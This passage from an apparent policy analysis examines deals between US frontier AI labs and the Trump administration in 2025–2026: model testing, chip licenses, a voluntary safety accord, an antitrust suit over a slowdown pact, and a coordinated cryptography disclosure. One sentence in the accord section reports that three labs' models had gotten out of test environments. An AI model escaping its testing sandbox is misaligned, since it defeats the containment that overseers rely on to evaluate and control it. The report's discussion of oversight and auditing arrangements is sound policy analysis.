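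Changes at CAISI could make the labs more cautious. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A lab that has angered the president might hesitate to share an unreleased model if political staff could see the results, and it could stop sharing models because the agreements are voluntary.

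### What each side gave in 2025

The table lists the main things the labs and the administration gave each other in 2025. An item counts as conditional if the giver made it depend on something the other side did. The last column is a judgment, and readers could reasonably disagree with some entries.

| Item | Given by | Received by | Conditional? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Administration | All five labs | No | Yes; Republicans had promised it in 2024 |
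| Faster permits and a list of federal sites | Administration | Labs and data center developers | No | Yes; Trump wanted data centers, and Biden had already ordered leases |
| White House launch for Stargate | Administration | OpenAI and its partners | Informally; they had to bring an investment to announce | No |
| Support for preemption | Administration | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No | Yes; Sacks opposed state AI laws himself |
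| Survival of the federal testers | Administration | Labs and the public | No | Unclear |
| Pentagon awards | Administration | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Yes; the labs had to develop prototypes | No |
| Licenses to sell chips to G42 | Administration | Nvidia, and indirectly OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Data center investment | OpenAI and its partners | Administration, as a political success | No | Partly; work in Texas began in 2024 |
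| Access to models for testing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Administration | No | Yes; the agreements dated from 2024 |
| Chatbots for $1 or less per agency | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Federal agencies | Yes; the labs got government-wide deals | Probably not at that price |
| Compliance with the "woke AI" rules | Labs selling to agencies | Administration | Yes; agencies could end a contract | Mostly; the labs already published similar documents |
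| Help with the Genesis Mission | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | National laboratories | Yes; both sides agreed to collaborate | Partly; some work had already begun |
| $1 million gifts to the inauguration | Google, Meta | Trump's inaugural committee | No stated condition | Unclear |

The four clearly conditional items were real but fairly small bargains over what the government would use and on what terms. The administration attached no comparable conditions to the larger items, such as the repeal of Biden's order or its support for preemption.

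The chip licenses are harder to classify. The Commerce Department allowed G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Commerce could have refused, so it had something to trade, but OpenAI did not publicly promise anything in return.

Faster permits gave officials little to bargain with, because slowing Stargate down would have delayed a project Trump had announced himself.

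Supporters of the bargain explanation can reply that the most important trades were unspoken. An executive who appears beside the president may expect a sympathetic hearing later, and neither of them would write that down. But even an unspoken trade should become visible when one side stops doing its part. Anthropic disagreed with the White House in 2025, yet it lost no visible government business as a result and joined the Genesis Mission that December. Until 2026, the administration did not seem to require much political loyalty from the labs in return for treating them well as suppliers.

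The government licensed Nvidia's H200 sales in return for a share of the price, which was a much clearer exchange than most of the labs' arrangements. Either side could stop the trade, because the government could refuse the next license and Nvidia could refuse to ship the next order.

### Could either side keep its promises?

The White House could not reliably deliver its side of a bargain, because it needed Congress for preemption and had trouble settling its own position. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump dropped a draft order on frontier AI on May 21, 2026, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

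Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it directed officials to design a framework for labs to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before wider release, and it ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licenses. CAISI had already tested unreleased models, although another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

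Competition makes voluntary promises harder for the labs to keep. Suppose two labs have similar models ready and, to use invented numbers, releasing a month before the other is worth $300 million in sales, while the government's goodwill is worth $100 million. If both labs wait, each gets the goodwill and neither loses customers. But each would do better by releasing first, so a promise to wait would probably fail unless someone could enforce it. The real cost of waiting may be much lower, because testers can work while a lab prepares its launch. That may be part of why five companies have agreed to CAISI's tests.

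Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone is keeping to the June order's terms. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert could catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, which don't depend on money from the labs, and publishing the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early.

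The government could still use other powers against a lab. In the same month that Trump ruled out mandatory licensing under the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, set off those events. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so a lab may struggle to maintain a common position even with its own backers.

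### The September accord

The closest thing to a group promise came on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Three of the six had recently disclosed that their models had gotten out of test environments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company would control its models' risks, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

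The accord created no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei described it as only "a start".

In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company breaks a promise.

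California's SB 53 might make the accord partly enforceable. If a lab wrote the accord's audits into the safety framework it publishes under that law and then skipped them, the state could sue. The fines are too small to deter these companies, but the accord itself contains no penalty. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the White House might lose the best available way to enforce the accord.

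A bargain would be stronger if the government offered something the labs need continually, such as advanced chips. Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of these chips only if it accepts oversight. A lab that broke the rules could then lose access to its next generation of hardware. But export controls cover foreign sales, so rationing chips inside the United States would probably require Congress to act. Belfield acknowledged that the plan would be less useful if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power.

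### How dependence changes the bargain

Bargaining power also shifts once one side has spent its money or granted its favor. A company can threaten to build a planned data center somewhere else, but it can't move a finished one, so local officials could then raise taxes or impose new conditions. This is probably one reason SB Energy has been negotiating 15 years of tax terms for OpenAI's Ohio campus before most of it is built.

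A federal permit shifts power toward the company, because officials can't easily revoke it once construction is finished. But the Energy Department will still control the federal land at the Ohio site long after permitting ends, which gives it more lasting influence there than Trump gained over Stargate from its White House launch.

Agencies can become dependent on labs too, as critics of the $1 chatbot deals warned. Having several suppliers limits a lab's power to raise prices or refuse new terms, but it helps less when one model is clearly better. That may be why the NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation.

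### The antitrust problem

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to slow the improvement of their products. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how four consumers used these statements to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on September 18.

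The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public and that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The companies could answer that discussing dangerous test results is different from agreeing to delay a product, but the difference shrinks if the discussion persuades them all to delay.

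The government could offer the labs a waiver as part of a real bargain, because it would let them make promises as a group. The administration was hostile to the idea and called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning that the biggest companies wanted protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Their suspicion of a broad exemption is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leaders' profits. It is less persuasive against a waiver that covers only the exchange of safety information.

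Eleven days after the consumers sued, Trump had the companies sign an accord promising to meet regularly about safety standards. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies would struggle to argue that the government made them meet.

### The warning about encryption

Cooperation without a formal exchange can still work when both sides badly want the same result. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government before the public and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to their joint statement of December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Three days earlier, the NSA had urged a faster move to newer cryptographic standards.

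*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the labs and the administration also coordinated their public statements after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The labs could have made things worse by publishing their methods, as could officials by blaming the labs for the danger.

Neither company announced receiving anything in return, and Anthropic cooperated after spending much of the year in court against the Pentagon. Both companies also had a practical reason to be careful. They don't plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, and a careless disclosure could have helped attackers before then.
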